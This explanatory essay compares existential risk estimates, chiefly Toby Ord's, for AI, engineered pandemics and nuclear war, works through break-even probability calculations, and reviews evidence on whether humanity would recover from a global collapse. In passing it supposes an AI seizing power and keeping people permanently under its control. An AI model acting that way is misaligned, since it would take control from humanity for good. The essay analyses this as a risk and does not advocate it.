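# Break-even probabilities: what would make nuclear war or engineered pandemics as great an existential risk as AI

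## The published ranking and what its numbers mean

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity's future for good rather than set it back for a while. Researchers have published lists estimating the probability of each such risk, and these usually rank artificial intelligence first, engineered pandemics second, and nuclear war far behind. AI ranks above nuclear war even though thousands of nuclear warheads exist and nobody is known to have built an AI that could take over the world. This is largely because of what people expect to happen after the disaster. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, but people who lost control of the world to a powerful AI might never get it back. How wrong would these assumptions about recovery have to be for AI to no longer rank first?

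The best-known list is the work of Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on the subject, Ord estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a long podcast interview, took him through the table. These are the rows that matter here, with his total:

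| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Ord rates AI as three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, and it makes up more than half of the total risk. He gives climate change the same estimate as nuclear war, natural pandemics 1 in 10,000, and asteroids and comets about 1 in a million. He also gives unforeseen human-made dangers 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found that estimate surprisingly high. In a passage quoted in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, Ord warns that the total is very sensitive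 to the top few risks, which are among the least well understood.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The figures in the table depend on Ord's strict definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord distinguishes three forms by what is left afterwards. Extinction leaves no humans. Unrecoverable collapse leaves people, but civilization is gone everywhere and never returns. Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilization intact but locked into a form with little or no value. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the term "existential risk" into this debate in 2002, had used a similar definition. His first version, reproduced in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, covers outcomes that annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

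A disaster that kills billions of people is therefore not necessarily an existential catastrophe, though this can sound callous. Ord expressly excludes new dark ages, even though he thinks they would be terrible. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference article *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse only if it is both global and irreversible. A worldwide collapse that people eventually reverse is classed as a global catastrophe instead.

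The idea comes from Derek Parfit, who supervised Ord's doctorate. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* traces Ord's book to the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit imagined a nuclear war that killed 99% of people. With today's population, about 80 million would survive. Over enough centuries their descendants might rebuild what the war had destroyed and carry on for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which Ord puts at hundreds of millions of years. If the war killed everyone, none of those later generations would live. Parfit held that going from 99% killed to 100% would be far worse than going from peace to 99%.

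Readers who reject that moral view can still use Ord's table, but it doesn't show how many people each hazard is likely to kill. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would add nothing to the 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war if humanity recovered a thousand years later. An AI takeover in which nobody died would count in full if it left people permanently stuck in a world of little value.

Ord also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before the deaths. A war in 2090 that sent civilization into a decline it could never halt would fall within the hundred years his estimates cover, even if people did not abandon the last city until 2400.

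### Two chances behind each figure

Each figure in the table thus combines the probability that the disaster happens with the probability that humanity fails to recover if it does.

Suppose someone keeps family photographs on a laptop, with copies online. The laptop has a 1 in 5 chance of breaking this year, and the copies would turn out to be useless only 1 time in 100, so the chance of losing the photographs for good this way is 1 in 500. There is also a 1 in 50 chance that a hacker breaks into the owner's accounts. Half the time, the hacker would wipe the laptop and every copy, so the chance of permanent loss from hacking is 1 in 100. The hacker is the bigger threat to the photographs, even though a breakdown is ten times as likely. This ranking depends on how reliable the copies are, and the two threats would be equal if the copies failed 1 time in 20.

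The chance of a breakdown corresponds to the event probability, *p*, which is the chance that an event such as a full-scale nuclear war happens in the period. The chance that the copies fail corresponds to the non-recovery probability, *q*, which is the chance that the war, if it happens, becomes an existential catastrophe. Ord publishes their product, *r* = *p* × *q*, which is the existential risk from the hazard. His 1 in 1,000 is therefore the chance that a nuclear war happens and becomes an existential catastrophe. The chance of a nuclear war must be at least that high and could be much higher.

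For AI, the event is a loss of human control, and the permanence factor, *s*, is the chance that this loss permanently destroys humanity's potential. It enters the calculation in the same way as *q*, but has a separate name because "recovery" suggests rebuilding from ruins, whereas people who had lost control to an AI would have to take it back from a system that might be working to stop them.

The evidence for the two factors can differ greatly in quality, even for one hazard. Asteroids are the clearest case. Astronomers put the chance of a strike by a rock ten kilometres across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the coming century, that chance, *p*, is at most a hundredth as large, because they have used telescopes to plot the paths of the big asteroids they know of, and none will hit. It is much less certain what would follow an impact, including whether stockpiled food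 would be enough, or whether people could deflect the rock in time. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this kind of uncertainty affects all his estimates, even for a hazard as well studied as this one.

For AI, it is unclear even which events the figure covers. Besides an AI that schemes to seize power, MichaelA lists as candidates a system that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, one that obeys a malicious owner, and one that destabilizes nuclear strategy as a side effect of its normal work. When he discusses AI in the book, Ord focuses on the seizure of power. He also mentions the threats of deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI, but does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it does not, his full estimate for AI would be higher than the one in the table.

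### Best guesses that allow for a response

Ord calls the figures his own subjective estimates. In the interview he says that he tried to keep them separate from the book's scientific numbers, which a reader can stand by, and that readers can follow his arguments without having to accept the estimates. He still published them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these dangers and describe them only in words. A "serious" risk might be one in a million, like the risk of dying on a drive to the shops, which is enough to make people put on a seat belt, or it might be vastly higher. He wanted to convey the right order of magnitude, and his caption warns that each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

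MichaelA thought even this was too confident for such a topic, and noted that the estimates can be wrong by more in one direction than in the other. The risk from AI, which Ord puts at 1 in 10, could well be a hundred times lower, but it can't be a hundred times higher because no probability exceeds 100%. AI's estimate has less room to rise and more room to fall than any other in the table.

The figures also account for how people will respond to the risks. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, Ord would put the total at about 1 in 3. He expects people's response to halve that, and compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably remove before the trigger is pulled. He published the lower number because business as usual is hard to define, and because a probability in the ordinary sense is a best guess about what will happen, including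 what people do to reduce the risks.

This allowance probably narrows the lead that AI and engineered pandemics, taken together, have over nuclear war. Ord expects the response to come as AI and biotechnology mature, when near misses make their power impossible to ignore. The difference between 1 in 3 and 1 in 6 is about 17 percentage points, and nuclear war, which he puts at a tenth of a point, can hardly account for much of it. It is harder to say whether AI or engineered pandemics would gain more without the response, because the total does not show how much of the effort he expects to go to each.

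A single figure also doesn't show which factor an effort to reduce the risk would change. Arms control lowers *p* by making a war less likely, while a store of food lowers *q* by letting survivors keep a functioning society. Two people could agree with Ord's 1 in 1,000 and still disagree widely about *p* and *q*.

### What Ord has changed since 2020

Ord reviewed the estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, and concluded that nuclear risk had risen. He said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. New START, the main treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in two years and could not be renewed again, so he thought stockpiles, which had been shrinking since 1986, would most likely grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction,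 had also stopped funding it.

The invasion bears mainly on *p*, but larger arsenals could also raise *q*. Ord had not rated nuclear war higher partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and of no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilization. That reasoning depends on the size of current arsenals, so it weakens as they grow.

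He found the picture on pandemics mixed. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Laboratories kept making pathogens more dangerous for research, and language models threatened to give more people the skills for an attack. But scientists had several Covid vaccines ready within a year, while the previous record for a disease without a vaccine was ten years. Better genetic sequencing and cleaner indoor air could also protect against pathogens nobody has seen before.

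His verdict on AI was also mixed. The leading laboratories had moved from game-playing agents to language models, which do not inherently pursue goals and which learn a great deal about human values from their training text. But the largest technology companies had started to race one another. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, which he considered a clear improvement.

He gave no new numbers. He pointed out that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much. So "up" could mean that nuclear risk had doubled, but not that it had risen by anything close to the factor of one hundred needed to match AI.

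Ord has not given a revised table in his more recent interviews. In *Toby Ord – Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast recorded that November, he said that AI poses the most risk at the moment, especially for this decade. He said the case for AI risk had become less speculative since 2020, when he had called it the most speculative in the book. He also said that training by reward had made language models behave more like agents again, which weakened one of the reassurances from the 2024 talk.

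In July 2026, Ord spoke to Wiblin (2026), mainly about timelines, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. His median date for transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science, was 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century away. In 2020 he had given only even odds that anything more intelligent than humanity would exist within a hundred years, and a median of 2038 implies higher odds. His 1 in 10 estimate can therefore still hold only if he now thinks such a system is less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than he did in 2020, and he has published no figure that shows whether he does.

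## How to calculate a break-even probability

Someone who accepts Ord's estimate for AI might still suspect that he was too optimistic about recovery from a nuclear war. Nobody knows the non-recovery probability, because no full-scale nuclear war has happened, but a reader can still calculate how high it would have to be for the two risks to be equal and then judge whether that value is believable.

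Economists calculate break-even values when they have to decide on a project but can't pin down one of its costs. British civil servants call this a switching value, the value at which an option stops being worth the money. HM Treasury, in *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), works through an imaginary project with benefits of £3.54 million and running costs of £958,000. The planned initial investment of £2 million could therefore rise to about £2.58 million before the project stopped paying for itself. An analyst who distrusts the £2 million figure only has to judge whether the investment is likely to overrun by 29%.

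Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning to a catastrophic risk. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether faster science is still good for people if it also lets terrorists engineer new viruses sooner. Leaving aside disasters that end civilization, he found that the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year. Forecasts from superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-term questions, implied 0.0021% a year, and those from specialists implied 0.0385%. The specialists' figure was almost twenty times higher, but both were below the threshold, so Clancy could reach a conclusion without deciding which group was right. He could not do so once he included extinction. The specialists' estimate of that risk was about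 140 times the superforecasters', and the conclusion depended on whom to believe and on how much the long-run future is worth.

### Setting the two risks equal

Suppose hazard X has a 20% chance of happening this century, and that if it happens, there is a 5% chance humanity never recovers. The existential risk from X is then 20% × 5%, or 1%. Suppose also that the existential risk from AI is 4%.

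With the hazard's name in brackets, the two risks are:

*r*(X) = *p*(X) × *q*

*r*(AI) = *p*(AI) × *s*

Here *p*(AI) is the chance of losing control to AI, and *s* is the chance that the loss is permanent. To find the break-even *q*, hold everything else fixed and ask which *q* would make *r*(X) as large as *r*(AI):

*p*(X) × *q* = *r*(AI)

break-even *q* = *r*(AI) ÷ *p*(X)

For the invented hazard X, the break-even probability is 4% ÷ 20% = 20%. Anyone who accepts the other numbers but thinks humanity would have more than a 20% chance of failing to recover from X should rank X above AI.

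A reader might instead doubt that losing control to AI would be so permanent. In that case *s* is the unknown, and AI's risk has to come down to the level of X's:

*p*(AI) × *s* = *r*(X)

break-even *s* = *r*(X) ÷ *p*(AI)

If the 4% for AI came from a 10% chance of losing control and a 40% chance that the loss is permanent, the break-even *s* is 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%.

### A shortcut when only the product is known

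In the example *q* had to rise from 5% to 20%, which is four times its starting value, and *s* had to fall from 40% to 10%, which is a quarter. AI's risk was also four times that of X. This is the risk ratio, *k*:

*k* = *r*(AI) ÷ *r*(X)

The fours match because each risk is a product, so multiplying one factor by four multiplies the whole risk by four. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) relied on the same property in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, which splits the chance that a disaster causes extinction into three factors: the chance that it starts, the chance that it then grows to a global scale, and the chance that it then kills everyone. Halving any factor halves the chance of extinction. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, pointed out that there could be any number of factors.

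This makes it possible to use a list whose author never published the split. If the 4% for AI came from 5% × 80% instead of 10% × 40%, *s* would have to fall from 80% to 20%, again a quarter of its starting value. The split changes the starting and break-even values but not the factor between them.

Ord's table gives a risk ratio of 100 for nuclear war (10% ÷ 0.1%) and 3 for engineered pandemics (10% ÷ 3.3%). For nuclear war to be as great a risk as AI, *q* would have to be 100 times what Ord assumed, or *s* would have to be one hundredth of what he assumed. For pandemics, *q* would have to be three times as high, or *s* a third as high.

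These figures are factors, because percentage points would be misleading here. In the example, *q* has to rise by 15 points, which adds 3 points to the risk from X because X has a 20% chance of happening. If that chance were 2%, the same rise would add 0.3 points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing relative changes for this reason.

### The ceiling

If humanity were certain never to recover from X, the existential risk from X would equal the chance that X happens, which is 20%. The risk can't be higher than that, because the probability of never recovering can't exceed 100%. Since 20% is well above 4%, the existential risk from X could be greater than the 4% risk from AI.

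Now suppose that X has only a 2% chance of happening, with a *q* of 50%. The risk from X is still 1% and *k* is still 4, but the break-even *q* is now 4% ÷ 2%, or 200%, which is impossible. Even if X were certain to end humanity's future whenever it happened, it would be only half as great a risk as AI, so no argument about humanity's chances of recovery could make the two risks equal.

So a higher *q* can close the gap only if *p*(X), the chance that X happens at all, is at least as large as *r*(AI), the total existential risk from AI. It can reverse the order only if *p*(X) is larger.

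The test also works for someone who knows *q* but not *p*. *q* can rise *k*-fold only if it starts at 1/*k* or less, so a fourfold rise requires a *q* of 25% or less. With Ord's ratios, a rise in *q* alone can match the risk from AI only if the *q* behind his estimate is at most 1% for nuclear war and at most a third for engineered pandemics. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would break the nuclear figure down into something like a 5% chance of full-scale war and a 2% chance that it ends humanity's potential. That 2% is just above the limit, since it can't rise a hundredfold.

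The permanence factor *s*, by contrast, can fall to zero, so AI and the other hazard always pose equal existential risk at some value of *s*, though that value may be too low to believe.

Passing the ceiling test doesn't make a large change in *q* plausible, and multiplying *q* by the same factor can be much harder to justify from a high starting point. Howes discusses a scale based on odds, which stretches probabilities near 0 and 100%. Raising a probability from 5% to 20% changes the odds from 1:19 to 1:4, a little under a fivefold increase. Raising it from 24% to 96% also multiplies the probability by four, but it multiplies the odds by 76. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds, so the second change requires evidence sixteen times as strong. Reaching break-even for a hazard that only just passes the ceiling test therefore requires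 something close to proof that recovery would fail.

### Changing both assumptions at once

A sceptic may think that Ord was somewhat too hopeful about rebuilding and somewhat too gloomy about AI. The two corrections multiply, so each can be smaller than it would have to be on its own. If *q* for the invented hazard X doubles from 5% to 10%, the risk from X rises to 2%. If *s* also halves from 40% to 20%, the risk from AI falls to 2%. The two risks are then equal, whereas *q* would have to reach 20% if *s* stayed at 40%.

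The general rule is:

(factor by which *q* rises) × (factor by which *s* falls) = *k*

With Ord's figures, a tenfold rise in *q* and a tenfold fall in *s* would close the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war, if *q* can rise that far. For engineered pandemics, changing each by a factor of about 1.7 would be enough. Changes in the event probabilities affect the gap in the same way. If nuclear war had become twice as likely since 2020, and its existential risk had doubled as a result, the gap would now be fiftyfold.

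*q* still can't exceed 100%. In the version of the example where X has a 2% chance of happening and *q* is 50%, *q* can at most double, so at least a factor of two has to come from *s*.

A reason for changing one assumption may also affect the other. For example, someone might come to believe that humanity is bad at recovering from all disasters, including a loss of control to AI. If that doubles *q* from 5% to 10% and *s* from 40% to 80%, the risk from X becomes 2%, the risk from AI becomes 8%, and *k* is still 4. Pessimism about recovery lowers *k* only if it increases *q* by a larger factor than *s*.

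### Where the event begins

So far X has simply "happened" or not. Real disasters grow, and an estimate has to say at what size the event counts. Suppose X has a 20% chance of starting, a 25% chance of then spreading worldwide, and a 40% chance of killing most people if it does. Suppose also that humanity fails to recover from half of the disasters on that last scale and always recovers from anything smaller. The event can begin at any of these points:

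| What counts as the event | *p* | *q* | Existential risk from X | Break-even *q* if AI's risk is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X starts | 20% | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| X spreads worldwide | 5% | 20% | 1% | 80% |
| X spreads worldwide and kills most people | 2% | 50% | 1% | 200% (impossible) |

All the rows describe the same world. A narrower event has a lower *p* and a higher *q*, and their product stays the same as long as the narrower event still includes every case that could become an existential catastrophe. The choice between the first two rows would hardly matter for a large asteroid because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, an impact that causes any catastrophe would very probably cause a global one.

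The ceiling is different in every row, though, so what the ceiling test can prove also differs. In the first row, *q* includes the chance that X spreads and kills most people and the chance that survivors then fail to rebuild. Someone could therefore argue for a higher *q* just by arguing that X spreads more easily than people think. In the last row, *p* already includes the spread and the death toll, and *q* is only the chance that survivors fail to rebuild. If X fails the test there, it could still be as dangerous as AI, but doubts about rebuilding would not be enough to show it.

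The worst mistake is to take *p* from one row and *q* from another. For example, multiplying a 20% chance that X starts by a 50% chance of never recovering from its worst form gives an existential risk of 10%, which is ten times the true figure and would put X well ahead of AI.

This is easy to do by accident, because people use the same words for events of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030. They also estimated the chances of a nuclear catastrophe and of extinction through nuclear war. A single bomb on a city would count as the smallest of these events, so the probability of that event can't sensibly be combined with the chance of never recovering from an all-out war.

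Ord saw a similar difficulty in deciding how severe a collapse to analyse. He considers a collapse that leaves no civilization anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that this might be the wrong level. A smaller collapse, such as a return to pre-industrial life, could be so much more likely that it poses the greater danger overall, even though people would have a better chance of recovering.

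The event for AI can also be defined as starting at more than one point. Ord divides his 1 in 10 into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His event is the creation of the system, so the 20% covers both losing control and never regaining it. That figure should not be used as *s*, which applies only after control has been lost.

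### Comparing like with like

Even with the event fixed, the comparison is fair only if the two estimates cover the same period. Suppose the 4% for AI applied to the next thirty years, while the figures for X applied to the next hundred. If AI's yearly risk stayed constant, 4% over thirty years would become almost 13% over a hundred, and the break-even *q* for X would rise from 20% to about 64%.

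Clancy's conversion of Ord's figures into a yearly rate has a small mismatch of this kind. Clancy subtracted AI's 1 in 10 from the total of 1 in 6 and treated the remaining 1 in 15 as the chance of human extinction by 2100, or 0.08% a year. But Ord's estimates cover a hundred years from 2020, so the rate should be nearer 0.07%, and they include forms of collapse and dystopia that people would survive. The mismatch made no practical difference to Clancy's result, because he added the rate to much larger ones and rounded the sum to 2%.

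Confusing extinction with existential catastrophe can cause a bigger error. Suppose that the 4% for AI consists of a 1% chance of extinction and a 3% chance that people live on permanently under an AI's control, while the 1% for X is all extinction. X and AI are then equally dangerous if only extinction counts, but AI is four times as dangerous under Ord's definition. Either definition is valid, but it would be a mistake to compare a figure for AI that uses one with a figure for X that uses the other. The choice of definition probably matters most for AI, since Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone.

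Published estimates differ in this respect. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews some studies that estimate the chance of extinction and others that estimate the chance of a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilization. Philosophers haven't settled on one definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares four broad approaches, only one of which equates existential catastrophe with extinction.

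Each path to catastrophe should also count only once. For example, there might be a 0.5% chance that X strikes, that desperate governments hand power to an AI, and that they never get it back. An author might reasonably include this in the 4% for AI. If a reader also adds it to the risk from X, X rises from 1% to 1.5% and *k* falls from 4 to about 2.7 without any new evidence about either hazard. Even two independent hazards overlap slightly, because humanity can lose its future only once. The formula Howes gives for independent risks combines 4% and 1% into 4.96% rather than 5%.

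The overlap can be much larger for something that makes other dangers worse. Ord estimates that ruling out war between great powers for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, or roughly 1 in 60, which is about seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. He told Wiblin and colleagues that contributions of this kind overlap and need not add up to the total. Much of the reduction would presumably come from countries cooperating better on AI and engineered pandemics, so Ord's estimates for those hazards already include it. Counting the full 1 in 60 as risk from war would seem to close most of the gap with AI, but anyone who does so has to subtract the shared part from the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics before working out a new ratio.

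## Evidence on whether humanity would recover from a global collapse

Doubts about recovery can close the gap with AI only if *q* could plausibly reach its break-even value, and that depends on what would happen to the survivors. They might all die within a generation. They might also live on but lose civilization everywhere, and their descendants might never rebuild it. *q* therefore has three parts:

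- *e* is the chance that the disaster kills everyone, either at once or within about a generation.
- *c* is the chance that civilization collapses worldwide, if some people survive.
- *n* is the chance that people never rebuild it, if it collapses.

Putting these together gives:

*q* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *c* × *n*

If *e* is 1%, *c* is 30% and *n* is 5%, *q* is 1% + (99% × 30% × 5%), or about 2.5%, which is close to the 2% Ord suggested for a full-scale nuclear war. Raising *q* to 50% would require much more pessimistic assumptions. With *e* still at 1%, *n* would have to be just over 49% even if collapse were certain. If *c* stayed at 30%, *q* could not exceed 31% even if *n* were 100%.

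### Could the survivors all die?

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has probably studied *e* more closely than anyone else. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, took three imaginary disasters, assumed that each had brought civilization down, and asked whether the survivors would die out within a generation:

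| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate, as in a pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a much colder climate, as in a nuclear war | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Similar, as in a war with both nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

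Rodriguez's optimism depends partly on the "grace period", a term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding civilization. Survivors could live on food left in shops and grain stores, and use leftover tools, fuel and books, while they learned to farm and fish. She estimates that billions of survivors would use up these supplies in several months to a year. She expects many to die fighting over what was left, until so few remained that supplies could last a decade or more. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest goods would in theory last 50 years, though much of the food would spoil first.

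These figures are rough. In a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez said that if half the world died, supermarket food would last the survivors less than a week and grain a week or two. Famine would then come much sooner, but this probably makes little difference to the chance of extinction, since each death leaves more food for everyone else.

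Rodriguez considered the objection that most people today don't know how to feed themselves without shops. She looked at European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, such as the hundred or so men of the Franklin expedition, who did not know how the Inuit hunted. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them could carry on. She also found that a popular survival handbook contains most of the knowledge that would have saved the explorers.

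Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number of people needed for enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at between 100 and 1,000. If the 800,000 survivors of her worst case were scattered in bands of ten, each band would be too small alone, but it would need to search only an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Her main worry is that people might avoid each other for a generation out of fear of disease.

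She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people have died, leaving between 80,000 and 8,000 alive. Her estimate doesn't account for damage to the climate or infrastructure. If she is right, *e* is mostly the chance that the disaster itself kills almost everyone, as a pathogen designed to leave no survivors might.

Rodriguez describes the study as a first step, and she did parts of it quickly. She records the time she spent on each part, including about an hour on whether 800,000 people would survive droughts, epidemics and other natural shocks.

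### Are the survivors' fates independent?

Rodriguez also calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If what happens to one group has no bearing on the others, the chance that every group dies is 0.99 multiplied by itself 800 times:

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

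With 800 groups, humanity is almost certain to survive even if each group is almost certain to fail, because only one has to succeed. With 80 groups, the chance of extinction rises to 45%. It is also 45% if the 800 groups are in 80 regions and all the groups in a region live or die together.

Rodriguez gives good reasons to expect some independence between survivor groups' chances of recovery. The groups would be far apart and would rarely travel, so a drought or an outbreak in one place would spare the rest. They would also have different skills, since some would consist mostly of farmers and others mostly of lawyers. But she also lists things the groups would share, including a colder climate and perhaps shock and distrust after the collapse. They might even all end up in the one habitable part of Australia, where a single disaster could reach all of them.

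Even a 1% chance of something that kills every group, such as a cold spell too long for anyone to survive, would make the chance of extinction at least 1%, more than thirty times her figure.

Uncertainty about the 99% has a similar effect. Suppose every group has the same chance of dying out, and that chance is equally likely to be 98.1% or 99.9%, which still averages 99%. Extinction is practically impossible at 98.1% but has a 45% chance at 99.9%, so the overall chance is about 22%. It is this high because if survival is harder than expected, it is harder for every group at once.

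This does not refute Rodriguez, who deliberately chose 99% as an extreme figure and thinks 90% is the most anyone should assume for a group of 10,000. But the 1 in 3,000 is not an estimate of *e*. The calculation assumes that no single cause would reach everyone, and the case for a low *e* depends on her judgement that this is true.

She also leaves out everything after the first generation, including centuries of stagnation and any later catastrophe that strikes a weakened population. Those belong under *c* and *n*.

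### Would civilization collapse everywhere?

Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of almost all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, at the same time for more than six months. By that definition, civilization survives if even a few regions keep functioning. Most of the experts she spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that killing half the population, with no other damage, would cause every region to collapse.

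Dartnell and several Princeton researchers who study systemic risk were less confident, because modern systems depend heavily on each other. In one experiment that Rodriguez cites, participants ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities. Those who let the cities share spare power were 35 times more likely to black out all ten. Sharing saves money in normal times, but no city has spare power when all of them run short at once.

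The historical evidence is somewhat reassuring. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse of civilization. The video channel A Happier World says that Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. But medieval farmers did not need electricity or imported fertilizer, and the rest of Japan could still send help to Hiroshima, so neither case is much evidence about a disaster that cuts off every country's supplies at the same time.

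Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, is one of the more pessimistic recent works. According to the review *The people's history of collapse*, Kemp argues that inequality makes societies fragile and that today's global system may be more vulnerable than it looks.

The answer also depends on how severe a collapse has to be to count. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it is very hard to see how a nuclear war could cause the total collapse he analyses. The video from A Happier World, which summarizes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the philosopher William MacAskill, defines collapse as society losing the ability to make most industrial technology. This milder definition raises *c* and tends to lower *n*, so estimates of *c* and *n* have to use the same definition.

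### Farming began many times, industry only once

Ord's main reason for optimism about rebuilding is that civilization arose independently more than five times in different parts of the world. If the chance of civilization returning were only 10%, it would be odd for it to have appeared so often. Rodriguez (2022) makes a similar argument about farming in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* People in several regions took up farming within about 5,000 years of each other, after the last ice age gave way to a warm and stable climate. This suggests that people would take up farming again in a similar climate, but not that they would in a much worse one.

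Whether survivors would industrialize again is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in Britain. It might have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. But there might have been only one industrial revolution even if starting one was fairly easy, because trade was already carrying goods and ideas around the world, and other countries could copy Britain before they had time to industrialize independently.

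Some historians think that ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing. The Chinese had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery about seven centuries before Britain industrialized. Perhaps both societies were unlucky, or perhaps they lacked something rare that industrialization requires. Rodriguez found no consensus among academics.

She tried to put numbers on this anyway. Her best guess was that a farming society would take about 10,000 years to industrialize if history ran again, and her pessimistic guess was 90,000. She then estimated that survivors would reindustrialize 3 to 90 times faster, because they would start with ruins to copy, books to read and some of our institutions. That reduced the time to 100–3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000–33,000 years on her pessimistic one.

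The speed-up is the weakest part of the estimate. She calculated it by multiplying several guesses. The largest by far, which she calls very speculative, is that surviving institutions, norms and values would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster. The other guesses multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, so without this one, recovery might even be slower than the first time.

Books may help recovery less than they seem to. Rodriguez expects about 80,000 libraries in countries with very dry regions to survive even a nuclear war. But people can lose a skill even when they can still see what it produced, as they did with Roman concrete, and small populations are especially likely to lose skills that a teacher has to demonstrate.

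Rodriguez used these times to estimate the probability that humanity would recover before a natural hazard wiped it out. If rebuilding takes 30,000 years on average and natural extinction takes 870,000 years on average, a figure based on how long the human genus has survived, recovery comes first in 870,000 ÷ 900,000 of cases, or about 97%. Her full range with this extinction rate is 97% to 99.99%, which would put *n* at 3% or less. With a higher extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, based on the shorter record of our own species, her pessimistic estimate of the chance of recovery falls to between 32% and 93%.

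These figures assume that recovery is only a matter of time. If something blocks it permanently, humanity will go extinct before recovering, however low the rate of natural extinction is. So *n* must also include the chance of a permanent obstacle. The main candidates are a shortage of fuel, a hotter climate and a population too small to grow.

### Fuel, climate and population

Britain industrialized with easily accessible coal, much of which is now gone. Dartnell thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be at least very difficult. Rodriguez is less worried about a first recovery. She points out that a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could dig there without advanced technology, and could also burn charcoal. MacAskill roughly estimates a 95% chance of recovery with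 coal and 90% without it. In the earlier example, that drop raises *q* from 2.5% to about 4%. If collapse were certain, the same drop would raise *q* from about 6% to 11%.

The fuel argument gets stronger with each collapse. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* (2022), a forum post, suggests that every civilization will use up the easiest resources to reach, so a second rebuilding might have no useful coal left. Rodriguez agrees that resources might run out if humanity had to rebuild many times.

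She drafted her second study in 2019 and 2020 and has since become more pessimistic about the climate. When she published it in 2022, she marked it as outdated and warned that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. Her biggest concern was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, so humanity might stagnate for millennia. She has not published a revised probability.

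MacAskill is more hopeful about the climate. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes his argument that warming would hurt tropical farming, but that temperate regions would suffer less and frozen land further north would become usable. He was explaining why climate change is unlikely to cause a collapse, and a rich country can adapt in ways that survivors with hand tools could not. Still, if some regions stayed suitable for farming, people could start again there.

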